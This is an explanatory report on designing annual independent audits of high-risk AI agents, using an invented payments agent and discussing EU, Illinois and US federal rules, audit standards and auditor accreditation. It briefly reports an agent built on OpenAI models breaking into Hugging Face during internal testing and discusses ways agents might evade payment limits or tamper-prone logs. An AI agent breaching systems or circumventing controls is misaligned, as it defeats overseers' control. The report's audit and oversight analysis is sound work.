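# Annual independent audits of high-risk AI agents: accreditation, access, testing and reporting deadlines

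## What an independent audit of an AI agent is

In an independent audit of an AI agent, an outside party tests an organisation's use of the agent against stated criteria and signs an opinion on the result. The practice comes from accounting, where outside auditors check a company's figures for investors and lenders who cannot inspect the books themselves. A stricter version, for agents in high-stakes work, would have to be carried out every year by an accredited auditor, meaning one that an authorised body has recognised as competent and impartial. No law in force appears to require exactly this of companies that use agents. Anyone designing such an audit today has to draw on laws on related subjects, proposals and accounting practice.

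### Agents, deployments and an invented example

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes agents as AI systems that pursue complex goals independently, with limited human supervision. Agents act through tools, which are other software such as a database, an email account or a bank's payment interface. Each request to a tool is a tool call. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) treats the ability to use tools as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own, which only returns text. It also points out that the EU's AI Act does not define "agent". The Act regulates "AI systems", and agents meet every element of that definition.

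Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, treat agency as a matter of degree. A system that reads invoices, matches them and raises exceptions without approval between steps ranks high on their scale. A classifier that scores an application for a human to decide on ranks low, and they consider an ordinary model audit enough for it.

The auditor examines a deployment, which is one agent or group of agents in use for a stated purpose, together with its tools, permissions, data and human overseers. Software that is nearly harmless in one company, where it can only read a ledger and at worst produce a wrong report, can empty an account in another company that gives it payment rights.

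The example used throughout is an invented manufacturer that lets an agent pay its suppliers. The agent reads incoming invoices, checks them against purchase orders and delivery records, and instructs the bank to pay. In a year it makes 1.2 million tool calls and 60,000 payments, or about twenty calls per payment. It can make payments of up to 10,000 euros on its own, but a member of the finance staff must approve anything larger. At its peak it makes 200 payments an hour, so a fault then could send out up to 2 million euros in an hour without anyone's approval. Nannini and colleagues include an agent that validates invoices and triggers payment in their list of common types.

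### Three companies, three sets of records

The manufacturer bought this agent from a software company, which had built it on a language model trained by an AI company. The AI company is the developer, the software company is the provider, and the manufacturer is the deployer. EU law defines these roles slightly differently. Under the AI Act, whose wording the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reproduces, a provider is anyone who puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the market under their own name, and a deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority. A manufacturer that built its own agent would be both provider and deployer.

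If the agent pays a genuine invoice into a fraudster's account, the manufacturer has the invoice, the approved supplier list and the bank statement. The provider has the agent's code and instructions and their change history. If the agent runs on the provider's servers, the provider may also have the log of tool calls. The developer knows which version of the model answered and what text went in and out. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a model vendor sees only the calls to its model, not the agent's tools or the processing around them. So the developer's records don't show whether the money left the bank, and the manufacturer's records don't show why the agent accepted the new account number.

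Knowledge of the risks is scattered in much the same way. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) attributes this partly to commercial confidentiality and partly to suppliers who do not realise they have created a risk. Some risks also arise only when components from different companies are combined, and cannot be detected until the customer switches the system on. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly conclude that a model company cannot fully foresee what its model will do inside a particular agent with particular tools.

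The AI Act helps to bring the pieces together, but only for high-risk systems. Providers must keep automatic logs "to the extent such logs are under their control", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same limit for deployers, so neither has to keep logs that only the other controls. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a 2026 amendment that helps a company that adapts another provider's system for a high-risk purpose. The original provider must hand over technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and allow targeted access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system in that way. The high-risk duties now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. They probably wouldn't apply to a payments agent anyway, since Nannini and colleagues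 count a finance agent as high-risk only if it judges creditworthiness. Our manufacturer would have to secure its suppliers' records by contract.

Accountants have long dealt with this problem when auditing payroll bureaus and data centres. The standard ISAE 3402, reissued in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022), governs audits of companies whose services affect their customers' financial reporting. If such a company relies on a supplier, the auditor can use one of two methods. Under the inclusive method, the auditor also examines the supplier's controls. Under the carve-out method, the auditor leaves those controls out and examines only how the company monitors the supplier, which may mean checking that the company read an audit report on the supplier. The company must also list the controls it assumes its customers will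 run. In the example, the agent's provider would be the service company and the model developer its supplier, and the provider might assume that the manufacturer keeps its list of suppliers' bank accounts up to date.

For an agent, carving out the developer is the realistic choice, because a mid-sized manufacturer has little power to make a large AI company open its files. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) maintains that an audit of a downstream company would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model. That seems right for claims about how the agent will behave after the next model update, but too strong for claims about the past year. Bank records and purchase orders can show whether the agent paid the right people, even without any knowledge of the model.

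This audit covers deployments, whereas laws so far mostly apply to model developers. The closest existing law, Illinois's 2026 audit requirement, applies to the largest developers. Brundage and colleagues also leave out companies that only deploy or integrate other people's systems, reasoning that developers control the systems' basic capabilities. They expect high-risk settings to need deployment-level checks too, but do not design them.

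### How an audit differs from its neighbours

Researchers use the word "audit" loosely. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) defines AI auditing as measuring how well an agent would perform under its intended conditions, which most people would call an evaluation. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) includes red-teaming, where testers attack a system to find how it fails. Both are useful, but a bank or an insurer expects more from an audit report. It helps to ask who does each activity, what criteria they use, and what somebody signs at the end.

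| Activity | Who does it | Criteria | What somebody signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | The developer, or an outside laboratory | Test tasks and scores, often of the tester's own choosing | Usually nothing; the product is a score or a technical report |
| Red-team exercise | Specialists in attack, from inside or outside the company | A list of threats, seldom with a pass mark | Usually nothing; the product is a list of successful attacks |
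| Certification | A certification body | A published standard | A certificate that a product or management system meets the standard |
| Internal review | The company's own staff | Company policy and applicable law | A report to management or the board |
| Independent audit | An outside auditor | Criteria that the report's readers can also see | An opinion on a named deployment over a stated period |

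The last row follows ISAE 3000, the general standard for audits of things other than accounts. The IAASB, the accounting profession's international standard-setter, set it out in *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013). Under this standard, an auditor gathers enough suitable evidence to express a written conclusion, which must raise the confidence of people other than the party responsible for the subject. Here the manufacturer is the responsible party, and the people who need confidence might be its bank, its insurer or a regulator. Advisory work falls outside the definition, so a consultancy that helps the manufacturer set payment limits is not doing an audit.

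ISAE 3000 also defines two levels of assurance. For "reasonable assurance", the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states an opinion directly. "Limited assurance" requires less work, and the auditor reports only whether they found anything that suggests a material misstatement. Readers who miss the difference may take a limited assurance report with no such findings as confirmation that the agent works.

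People confuse audits with certification more often than with any other related practice, partly because certifiers carry out audits as part of their work. But a certificate attests that something conforms to a standard. It may cover a product design or a set of management procedures rather than what an agent did in a given period, such as the payments it made in a particular month.

Internal review can be rigorous and can use the same tests as an independent audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an agent that checks invoices. In one version, the company's internal audit team re-checks the agent's work with a second agent and the provider's logs, but an operator with access to the host machine could rewrite those logs without the team ever knowing. In another version, an outside firm catches the rewriting because it relies on records that reveal any later change. The argument is based on how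 the two arrangements are designed, and no measurements support it. The example also shows that hiring an outside firm is not enough by itself, because a firm that accepted the same rewritable logs would miss the same fraud.

Evaluations and red-team results can serve as evidence in an audit. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's seven-step protocol, attacks on the agent are the fifth step, just before the opinion. AI systems may help produce evidence at any step, but a named human with the authority to withhold the opinion must sign it.

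A harder objection is that independent audits may be impossible until people agree on what to measure. Respondents disagreed on this when the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for comments on AI accountability, and some warned of "audit-washing", in which weak criteria make a system look respectable. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024) nevertheless recommended mandatory audits for designated high-risk systems, and said that an audit should at least be able to validate claims about performance, limitations and governance controls. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that many agent tasks, such as allocating scarce housing assistance, have no single correct answer, which is one reason for the doubt. The objection has less force against an audit of controls, because whether an agent paid 14,000 euros without approval is a question of fact, even if two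 accountants might disagree on whether it should have queried a smudged invoice.

Even questions of fact need the right records. *Auditable Agents* (2026) sets out what an auditor must be able to establish about a single action, as a verdict with five parts:

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

Here $s$ is the action, say a payment of 9,900 euros to a supplier with new bank details, and $c$ is the context in which the agent took it. The term $\nu$ is the finding, either "comply" or "violate", under a stated policy. The term $r$ identifies the component or chain of components responsible, and $\sigma$ is the guarantee that nobody has tampered with the supporting record. Each part can fail by itself. If the manufacturer has no written rule on changed bank details, the auditor cannot assign a value to $\nu$, however good the logs are. An opinion on a year's work generalises over 60,000 payments,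 so it has little support if the auditor cannot judge individual payments.

### Good design and a year of working

A control is a rule or mechanism that prevents or catches errors, such as the 10,000-euro limit. Auditors check whether a control is well designed and whether it operates effectively. *AS 2201*, the standard for audits of controls over financial reporting from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, makes this distinction. A control is well designed if it would prevent or detect the errors and frauds that matter when competent people with the right authority operate it as prescribed. It operates effectively if it runs as designed and the people operating it have that competence and authority.

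The payment limit could fail on design in several ways. The agent might be able to settle an 18,000-euro invoice in two payments of 9,000, or the limit might exist only as a sentence in the agent's instructions, which the model will usually follow but occasionally may not. AS 2201 generally treats automated controls as lower-risk if the company's general IT controls are sound. That presumption suits a limit in the bank interface, where fixed code rejects the payment, but hardly suits an instruction to a language model.

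To test whether the control operated, the auditor selects payments above 10,000 euros from across the year and checks that each was approved before the money left, by someone entitled to approve it. AS 2201 ranks the kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and reperforming the control. Asking alone is never enough. Written descriptions are also weak evidence, at least where the control is human supervision. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to produce an organisation chart, when the real evidence is a named reviewer, that person's decision authority, the trigger for stepping in, the escalation route and a record of what happened when the system misbehaved. A single lapse does not necessarily rule out a favourable opinion, since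 AS 2201 accepts that an effective control may show some deviations.

ISAE 3402 makes this distinction with two types of report. A type 1 report covers the description and design of controls on a given date. A type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked throughout a stated period, and describes the auditor's tests and their results. A yearly audit of an agent should resemble type 2, because an opinion as of a single date can miss failures earlier in the year. The American standard, AS 2201, calls for an opinion of that kind. If a company replaces a bad control during the year and the new one has run long enough to test, the auditor can skip the old one for that opinion. The manufacturer could therefore get a clean opinion in December on a payment limit repaired in September, even if the agent had made payments without an effective limit in the spring. An opinion on the whole year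 would have to cover those payments, and the auditor would need records from the spring. The AI Act's log rules, even where they apply, only require logs to be kept for at least six months.

### The order of the work

The process starts with a decision on whether the deployment needs an audit. The auditor has to be accredited for this kind of work and independent of the company. The company gives the auditor access to its systems, records and staff. The auditor checks that the logs are complete and unaltered, tests whether people can override the agent and shut it down, and finds out whether the company noticed its incidents and reported them on time. The auditor then writes and signs the report, and the company files it with whatever authority requires it and publishes the part that outsiders may read.

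## Deciding which deployments must be audited

Legislators and regulators have used four criteria to decide which deployments need an audit: the computing power and money behind the model, the field in which the system works, what it may do without approval, and how much damage it could do. Most rules combine them. The criteria lead to different decisions when applied one at a time to the manufacturer's payments agent.

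| Line drawn by | Deciding fact | Payments agent today | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power and revenue | The size of the model's training run and its developer's income | Manufacturer outside; the model's developer possibly inside | Nothing the manufacturer does, unless it starts training very large models |
| Area of use | Whether the system does a listed job, such as judging credit or job applicants | Outside | Letting the agent decide which self-employed customers get credit |
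| Autonomy and permissions | What the agent can do before a person approves it | Inside | Taking away its right to pay |
| Possible loss | The worst plausible damage before someone stops it | Inside at a threshold of 1 million euros, outside at 1 billion | A tight limit that the bank enforces |

### Computing power and revenue

Illinois requires only the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. It was the first US state to do so, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists votes on the bill of 52 to 5 in the state senate and 110 to 0 in the house.

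The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies that meet two conditions. The company must have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Together with its affiliates, it must also have had gross revenues above 500 million dollars in the previous calendar year. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first meets both conditions if that is later. The law firm Latham & Watkins gives both dates. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with the state from January 2027, a year before it needs an auditor.

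Lawyers also describe the audit's scope differently. Levi and colleagues describe an audit of developers' compliance in general, while DLA Piper (2026) limits it to the section on "frontier AI frameworks", the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. The Illinois Act supports the narrower reading, because the auditor checks compliance with "this Section", which covers the framework, the reports that accompany new models, the regular summaries of risks from internal use, and a ban on misleading statements. The duty to report safety incidents to the state is in a different section.

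One clause suggests that Illinois's audits do cover incident reporting. It will let developers follow equivalent federal rules instead, but only if those rules require audits of incident reporting that are at least as strict as Illinois's own. That condition makes little sense if Illinois's audits don't cover incident reporting, so the drafters may have assumed that they do. Either way, an auditor would see part of how a developer handles incidents, because the framework has to describe how the developer identifies and responds to them.

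None of this applies to the manufacturer, which trains no models. The Illinois Act defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to someone else, so a company that only runs an agent in its own finance department is not deploying it under that definition.

The manufacturer would also learn little from the audit about the risk of bad payments. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in property damage, from a single incident. The kinds of conduct it lists include theft by a model without meaningful human oversight, so a payments agent that went badly wrong might meet that part of the definition, but it would hardly reach the damage threshold. At its peak rate of 2 million euros an hour, it would have to run unchecked for about 500 hours, or three weeks, to lose a billion euros.

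The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, uses the same computing threshold but counts AI development spending as well as revenue, both over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer has revenues above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion. A "very large" one has revenues above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion. A start-up that had earned $100 million and spent $2 billion would therefore need the federal audit but not the Illinois one.

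Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own frameworks. Very large developers would also need a government-licensed verification organisation to judge whether the framework and the safeguards behind it were adequate, with a report at least every six months. A developer could pass the first kind of audit by following a weak framework, so the bill tries to narrow that gap by having officials set minimum requirements for frameworks. An earlier draft, from June, would have required all large frontier developers to use a licensed verifier, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

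Supporters see the small number of companies as an advantage. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican author, co-sponsor Scott Franklin praised it for focusing on "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models and for sparing start-ups. Training runs and revenues are also fairly easy to check, and they don't change from week to week. But computing power becomes a worse measure of risk as training methods improve, because developers can get the same capabilities from a smaller run. The bill mentions these efficiency gains but only lets officials raise the thresholds, so Congress would have to pass another law to lower them.

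The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) shows how such thresholds can miss the cases they are meant to cover. This separate bill would require companies to be able to shut down their systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The agent broke in during an internal test, using a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to the breach that prompted it.

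### Where the federal bills stand

Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to committee on 23 July 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

The November midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic author, is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would reportedly add audits of recursive self-improvement, where AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. According to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, Obernolte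 hopes that before the new Congress meets on 3 January, the House will approve an AI bill from the summer. Any bill that Congress has not passed by then lapses.

For deployers, the most important part of the FRONTIER Act may be a clause that preserves state rules on deployers and users. As introduced, the act would stop states from imposing new audit duties on AI developers, but a state could still require audits of payments agents. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the clause and names the Illinois law, which requires audits of developers, among those the act would displace. The rewrite of the act would also restrict Illinois less. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan's outline of 19 November would let more protective state laws survive. She had not published the full text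 by the end of that month.

At a Washington panel on 1 December, a Utah legislator was not confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and a privacy advocate did not expect it to (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The third panelist, from a technology trade group, expected some federal movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

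On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord covers only its signatories, so it places no duty on the manufacturer and gives it no right to see what the external auditors find at its model supplier.

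### Area of use

The EU's AI Act mostly classifies systems by what people use them for. Under Article 6, an agent can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU product law already requires an outside assessor to check, as with many medical devices. It can also be high-risk because it does one of the jobs listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

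A system on the second list can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human's assessment. The provider makes this decision itself and must document its reasons before the system goes on the market. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people.

Nannini and colleagues concluded that Annex III covers a finance agent only if it judges creditworthiness. The manufacturer's agent can send out 2 million euros in an hour, but that power has no effect on its classification. If the manufacturer also sold parts to self-employed mechanics and let the agent decide which of them may pay in 30 days, the agent would probably become high-risk, because it would be assessing individuals' creditworthiness. This would be so even though a mechanic's credit line might be only 2,000 euros.

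The AI Act draws the line there because it is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and a refusal of credit can harm a mechanic more than a misdirected payment harms a company. Audits meant to prevent large financial losses need a different criterion.

High-risk status doesn't necessarily bring in an outside assessor either. Article 43 sets out how a provider shows that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, and the route depends on the kind of system:

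- **Biometrics.** The provider may assess its own system if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU has formally recognised, or the Commission's own common specifications. Without them, it must use a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for such assessments.
- **The other seven areas in Annex III.** The provider assesses itself, without a notified body.
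- **Regulated products.** The provider follows the procedure in the product's own legislation, which for many products includes a notified body.

An agent that decides on consumer loans would therefore be high-risk, but its provider would still check its own work. Unlike a yearly audit, the procedure takes place before the system goes on the market and again after a substantial modification. The duty falls on the provider, so even a notified body would not normally check whether the manufacturer's staff approved the payments they were supposed to approve.

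The 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the areas in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) also selects agents by how they are used. It concerns agents that consumers use for online shopping and similar tasks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). CyberScoop reported that, under the draft, the Federal Trade Commission would certify independent bodies to vet the companies that sell such agents. Among the federal bills, this comes close to an outside check on agents themselves, but it would examine vendors, and only for agents that act on large consumer platforms. The bill would not cover the manufacturer's agent, which pays suppliers through a bank.

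### Autonomy and permissions

A rule could instead depend on what the agent can do. Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale of agency suggests this approach. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has published similar voluntary guidance, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Companies that follow it consider, among other things, which outside systems an agent can reach, whether it can change data or only read them, and whether its actions are reversible.

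By this measure, the payments agent clearly requires an audit, because it can move up to 10,000 euros without approval and the company may not get the money back. A version that could only draft a payment list would not require one. An auditor can check most of this in an afternoon by looking at the agent's credentials and the settings in the bank's interface.

A test based only on permissions would include agents that don't need an audit, such as one that books meeting rooms without approval. It can also miss agents whose human approval is a formality. If one clerk approves 300 payments in an afternoon, the agent has more autonomy in practice than its settings suggest. An agent without payment rights may also be able to instruct another agent that has them, so whoever decides which deployments must be audited has to check the permissions of every agent it can instruct, directly or through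 other agents.

Many companies couldn't apply such a rule today because they don't know which agents they have. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) notes that employees can activate agents themselves and that others arrive inside purchased software. To address this problem, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September 2026. The bill would direct NIST, the US standards agency, to write standards for finding agents, verifying who built them, monitoring them and revoking their access.

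NIST would have a year after enactment to do this, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). The standards would also cover a continuous inventory of agents and tamper-proof logs. They would be voluntary for most organisations, though federal contractors would face pressure through procurement. Neither Axios nor Gottheimer's office mentions an outside audit. If the manufacturer sold nothing to the US government, it could ignore the standards, but it would still need this kind of inventory to decide which of its agents to audit.

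### Possible loss

The remaining approach is to estimate the damage a system could cause. Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reserves its highest class for systems that could significantly harm life, health, legal rights or the public interest, and requires outside certification for a designated group of them. The Illinois Act's billion-dollar figure is also a loss threshold, but it defines the risks a developer must manage and doesn't affect which companies the Act covers.

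For a payments agent, the arithmetic is simple:

$$L = \min(n \times c \times t,\; B)$$

Here $n$ is the number of payments the agent can make in an hour, $c$ is the largest payment it can make without approval, and $t$ is the number of hours before someone notices a fault and stops the agent. $B$ is the most money the bank would release in that time, given the account balance and any limit the bank enforces. With 200 payments an hour, 10,000 euros per payment and one hour, the loss could reach 2 million euros. If a fault starts on Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday morning, 60 hours later, the product rises to 120 million euros. An account holding 3 million euros would be empty long before then, so the loss would be limited to $B$.

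The term $t$ is hard to estimate because it depends on whether people notice faults and can stop the agent, which is a large part of what the audit is supposed to test. A company that assumes its staff would step in within five minutes gets a possible loss of about 167,000 euros, and may conclude that it needs no audit. If that assumption is wrong, nobody would find out without an audit. Using the longest period when nobody watches the agent is safer, unless a recent drill supports a shorter time. For the same reason, $c$ and $B$ should reflect only limits that work outside the agent, not its instructions.

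The formula also measures only money. It leaves out harms such as a hospital patient getting the wrong dose or a tenant wrongly losing housing assistance, and it would be a mistake to invent a monetary value for them. The result is the maximum possible loss. The likely loss is much smaller, because most faults would misdirect only some payments. Using the maximum is acceptable for deciding which deployments to audit, because it can be calculated from a few settings, while estimating the likely loss requires a forecast of how the agent will fail.

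### When companies judge their own coverage

Whatever criterion a law uses, the company is usually the first to decide whether its agent needs an audit. New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring software and has been enforced since July 2023, is an example. It bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results.

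The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and the city's rules interpret this narrowly. A tool counts if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Only the employer knows how much weight it gives a score, and an employer that decides its tool falls outside the law doesn't have to tell anyone.

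For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports, or fewer than one for every twenty employers, and 13 notices telling candidates about the tools. The study could not establish how many of the other employers had broken the law. Each may have used no such tool, decided that its tool didn't count, or ignored the rule, and an outsider can't tell which. The researchers called this situation "null compliance".

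The New York State Comptroller later reviewed the city's enforcement in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The city department in charge had received only two complaints about such tools in about two years. It had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential cases, though they had no final ruling on any of them.

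A similar rule for agents would probably work less well. Job applicants know that they applied and didn't get an interview, and some will wonder why. A supplier whose payment went to the wrong account sees only that the payment is late and may never learn that an agent was involved. A law that relies on complaints to find companies that wrongly excluded themselves will therefore receive very few about payments agents.

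A fairly inexpensive remedy would be to require a company that decides against an audit to write down the facts behind the decision, have a named manager sign the record, and keep it for inspection. The AI Act's exemption for low-risk uses in Annex III already works somewhat like this. A regulator could then sample these decisions, which New York's regulator had no way of listing. A company could still lie, but a regulator could pursue a false statement in a signed document much more easily than silence.

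### Whether to cover deployers at all

Audit laws have so far mainly targeted developers, and there are arguments for keeping it that way. Developers control the systems' basic capabilities, as Brundage and colleagues argued. They are also few in number and have money. Extending audits to deployers could bring in thousands of companies, many of which bought an agent as they would buy accounting software and know little about how it works.

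Keith reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, said at the December panel that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure and against which standards, perhaps with help from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Schruers also warned that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most and could drive some services out of a state. He was talking about AI regulation in general, but inconsistent state audit rules for agents would be a good example of the problem.

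CCIA's chief economist estimated that if Congress overrode the states' AI laws, the federal budget would be better off by roughly $600 billion in total by the end of 2035. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about AI adoption and productivity, and most of the sum is extra tax revenue. The estimate includes no separate figure for what an audit would cost a deployer, so it doesn't show whether such audits would be worthwhile.

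NTIA's respondents raised the same doubt about what an audit would measure, and again it has less force against an audit of controls. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator on the panel, said his state was considering whether to make audits mandatory and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their auditors. He sensed strong public support. His own proposal concerns AI companies' safety protocols, though, so it would not by itself apply to the manufacturer.

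The main argument for covering deployers is that they decide how much damage an agent can do. The developer of the model behind the payments agent doesn't know about the 10,000-euro limit and can't see whether anyone watches the agent on Saturdays, so even an excellent audit of that developer wouldn't cover either. NTIA's recommendation of mandatory audits for designated high-risk systems would also be hard to carry out if auditors never looked at systems in use.

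Both sides have a point about cost, which auditors can partly address by not repeating the same work. If a hundred manufacturers buy the same payments agent, one audit of its provider can cover the code, logging and shutdown function for all of them. Each manufacturer's auditor would then only have to examine that manufacturer's own limits, approvals, supplier list and staff. Companies already handle payroll bureaus this way under ISAE 3402. The approach works less well for heavily customised agents, where little is the same from one customer to the next.

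The case for covering some deployers seems stronger than the case for exempting them all, provided the threshold is high enough to exclude most of them. A small company whose agent can lose at most 20,000 euros would spend more on the auditor than it could save.

### A scoping test

The following test combines the four lines. It is a proposal, and the threshold in step 4 is only an example.

1. **List every agent.** Record its purpose, tools, permissions and responsible manager, and include agents that came inside purchased software. Treat agents that share an account or can instruct each other as one deployment.
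2. **Check the law.** Find out whether the company itself trains very large models, and whether the agent does a job listed in the AI Act or in the rules of the company's own industry. If a law requires an outside assessment, the remaining steps can't remove that duty.
3. **Look for consequential actions.** Ask whether the agent can move money, control equipment, change records that others rely on, grant or refuse people something important, or give itself or another agent more access. If it can do none of these without real human approval, an internal review is enough.
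4. **Estimate the worst case.** Require an audit if the agent could cause death or serious injury, deprive someone of an essential service, or lose more than a fixed sum, say 1 million euros. Count only limits that the agent cannot change, and use the longest time for which nobody watches it.
5. **Sign the answer, including a "no".** Keep the facts behind it. Repeat the test once a year and whenever the agent gets a new tool, a higher limit, a new kind of task or a different model.

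The payments agent triggers no legal duty at step 2. At step 3 it counts as consequential because it can pay suppliers on its own. At step 4 it could lose 2 million euros in one hour at peak, so the manufacturer needs an audit.

It could also change the deployment. If the bank released at most 200,000 euros a day on the agent's instructions, even an unwatched weekend from Friday evening to Monday morning would cost no more than 800,000 euros over four calendar days, and the agent would fall below the threshold. On busy days, staff would have to release the remaining payments themselves, which would cause delays.

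## Accrediting the auditor

Once the manufacturer decides that its payments agent needs an audit, it must find an auditor, and almost anyone can use that title for AI work. Accreditation is meant to narrow the choice, but no scheme appears to cover yearly audits of agent deployments, so the manufacturer would have to settle for a firm with a related qualification.

### Who checks the checker

Each EU member state has a single national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority that evaluates private assessment firms and keeps monitoring them. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work for the German body but express their own views, describe this system in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. Accreditation bodies from other countries check each national body's work against an international standard, ISO/IEC 17011.

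An audit firm would have to apply for accreditation specifically for payments agents. Accreditation to certify food-safety systems would not carry over. Assessors would read the firm's procedures, look at its staff records and watch a team carry out an audit. They would not normally examine every auditor, so the firm itself has to decide what knowledge each role needs, check that each person has it and keep the proof. If it sent someone who had never seen a bank interface to test the 10,000-euro limit, it would risk its accreditation.

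A public authority or professional body licenses accountants after examinations and supervised practice, and they can sign an ISAE 3000 opinion without involving a national accreditation body. A law on agent audits would have to choose between accreditation and professional licensing, or accept both. For accreditation, the closest fit is probably ISO/IEC 17029, a standard for bodies that verify claims, including claims about past events such as "No payment above 10,000 euros left without approval last year."

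Firms advertise several sorts of recognition, and they are worth very different amounts to a customer.

| Recognition | Who gives it | What they check first | What a customer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | A national accreditation body | The firm's methods, staff and impartiality | The firm is competent for one defined kind of work |
| Licence or designation | A government | Whatever the law lists, sometimes including accreditation | The firm has an official status, which some work requires |
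| Registration | A government agency | Often little more than a complete form | Who the firm is and how it describes itself |
| Personal certification | A professional body | One person's exam results and experience | That person once knew the material |

ISACA, an association of IT auditors, certifies individuals through its Advanced in AI Audit certificate. The certificate may help a firm show that a team member is competent, but it doesn't show that the firm has a sound method or would resist pressure from a client.

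### California's register

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 sets up a public register, and SB 813 creates a more selective status.

Under the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency must open the register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. This is an audit of the controls, processes or systems around an AI system that are necessary for compliance with state law. An earlier version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), covered only audits that a state statute required. The enacted wording seems to cover voluntary audits too, if the controls, processes or systems they examine are necessary for that compliance.

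Even if the manufacturer were in California, its audit might fall mostly outside this definition, because the payment limit is the company's own rule. If the auditor also tested whether the agent handled personal data as state privacy law requires, that part would probably count, and the auditor would need to register.

An auditor must file:

- its business name and contact details;
- the California laws under which it conducts covered audits;
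- any relevant certifications or accreditations;
- a description of itself and its services, in at most 500 words;
- a standard operating procedure, which names the standards it applies and gives the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid.

The auditor may redact trade secrets from the procedure and must send corrections within 90 days of a material change. The agency publishes the filing under a registration number, next to a notice that the state does not endorse the auditor. The law does not require the agency to test an auditor's competence before registration.

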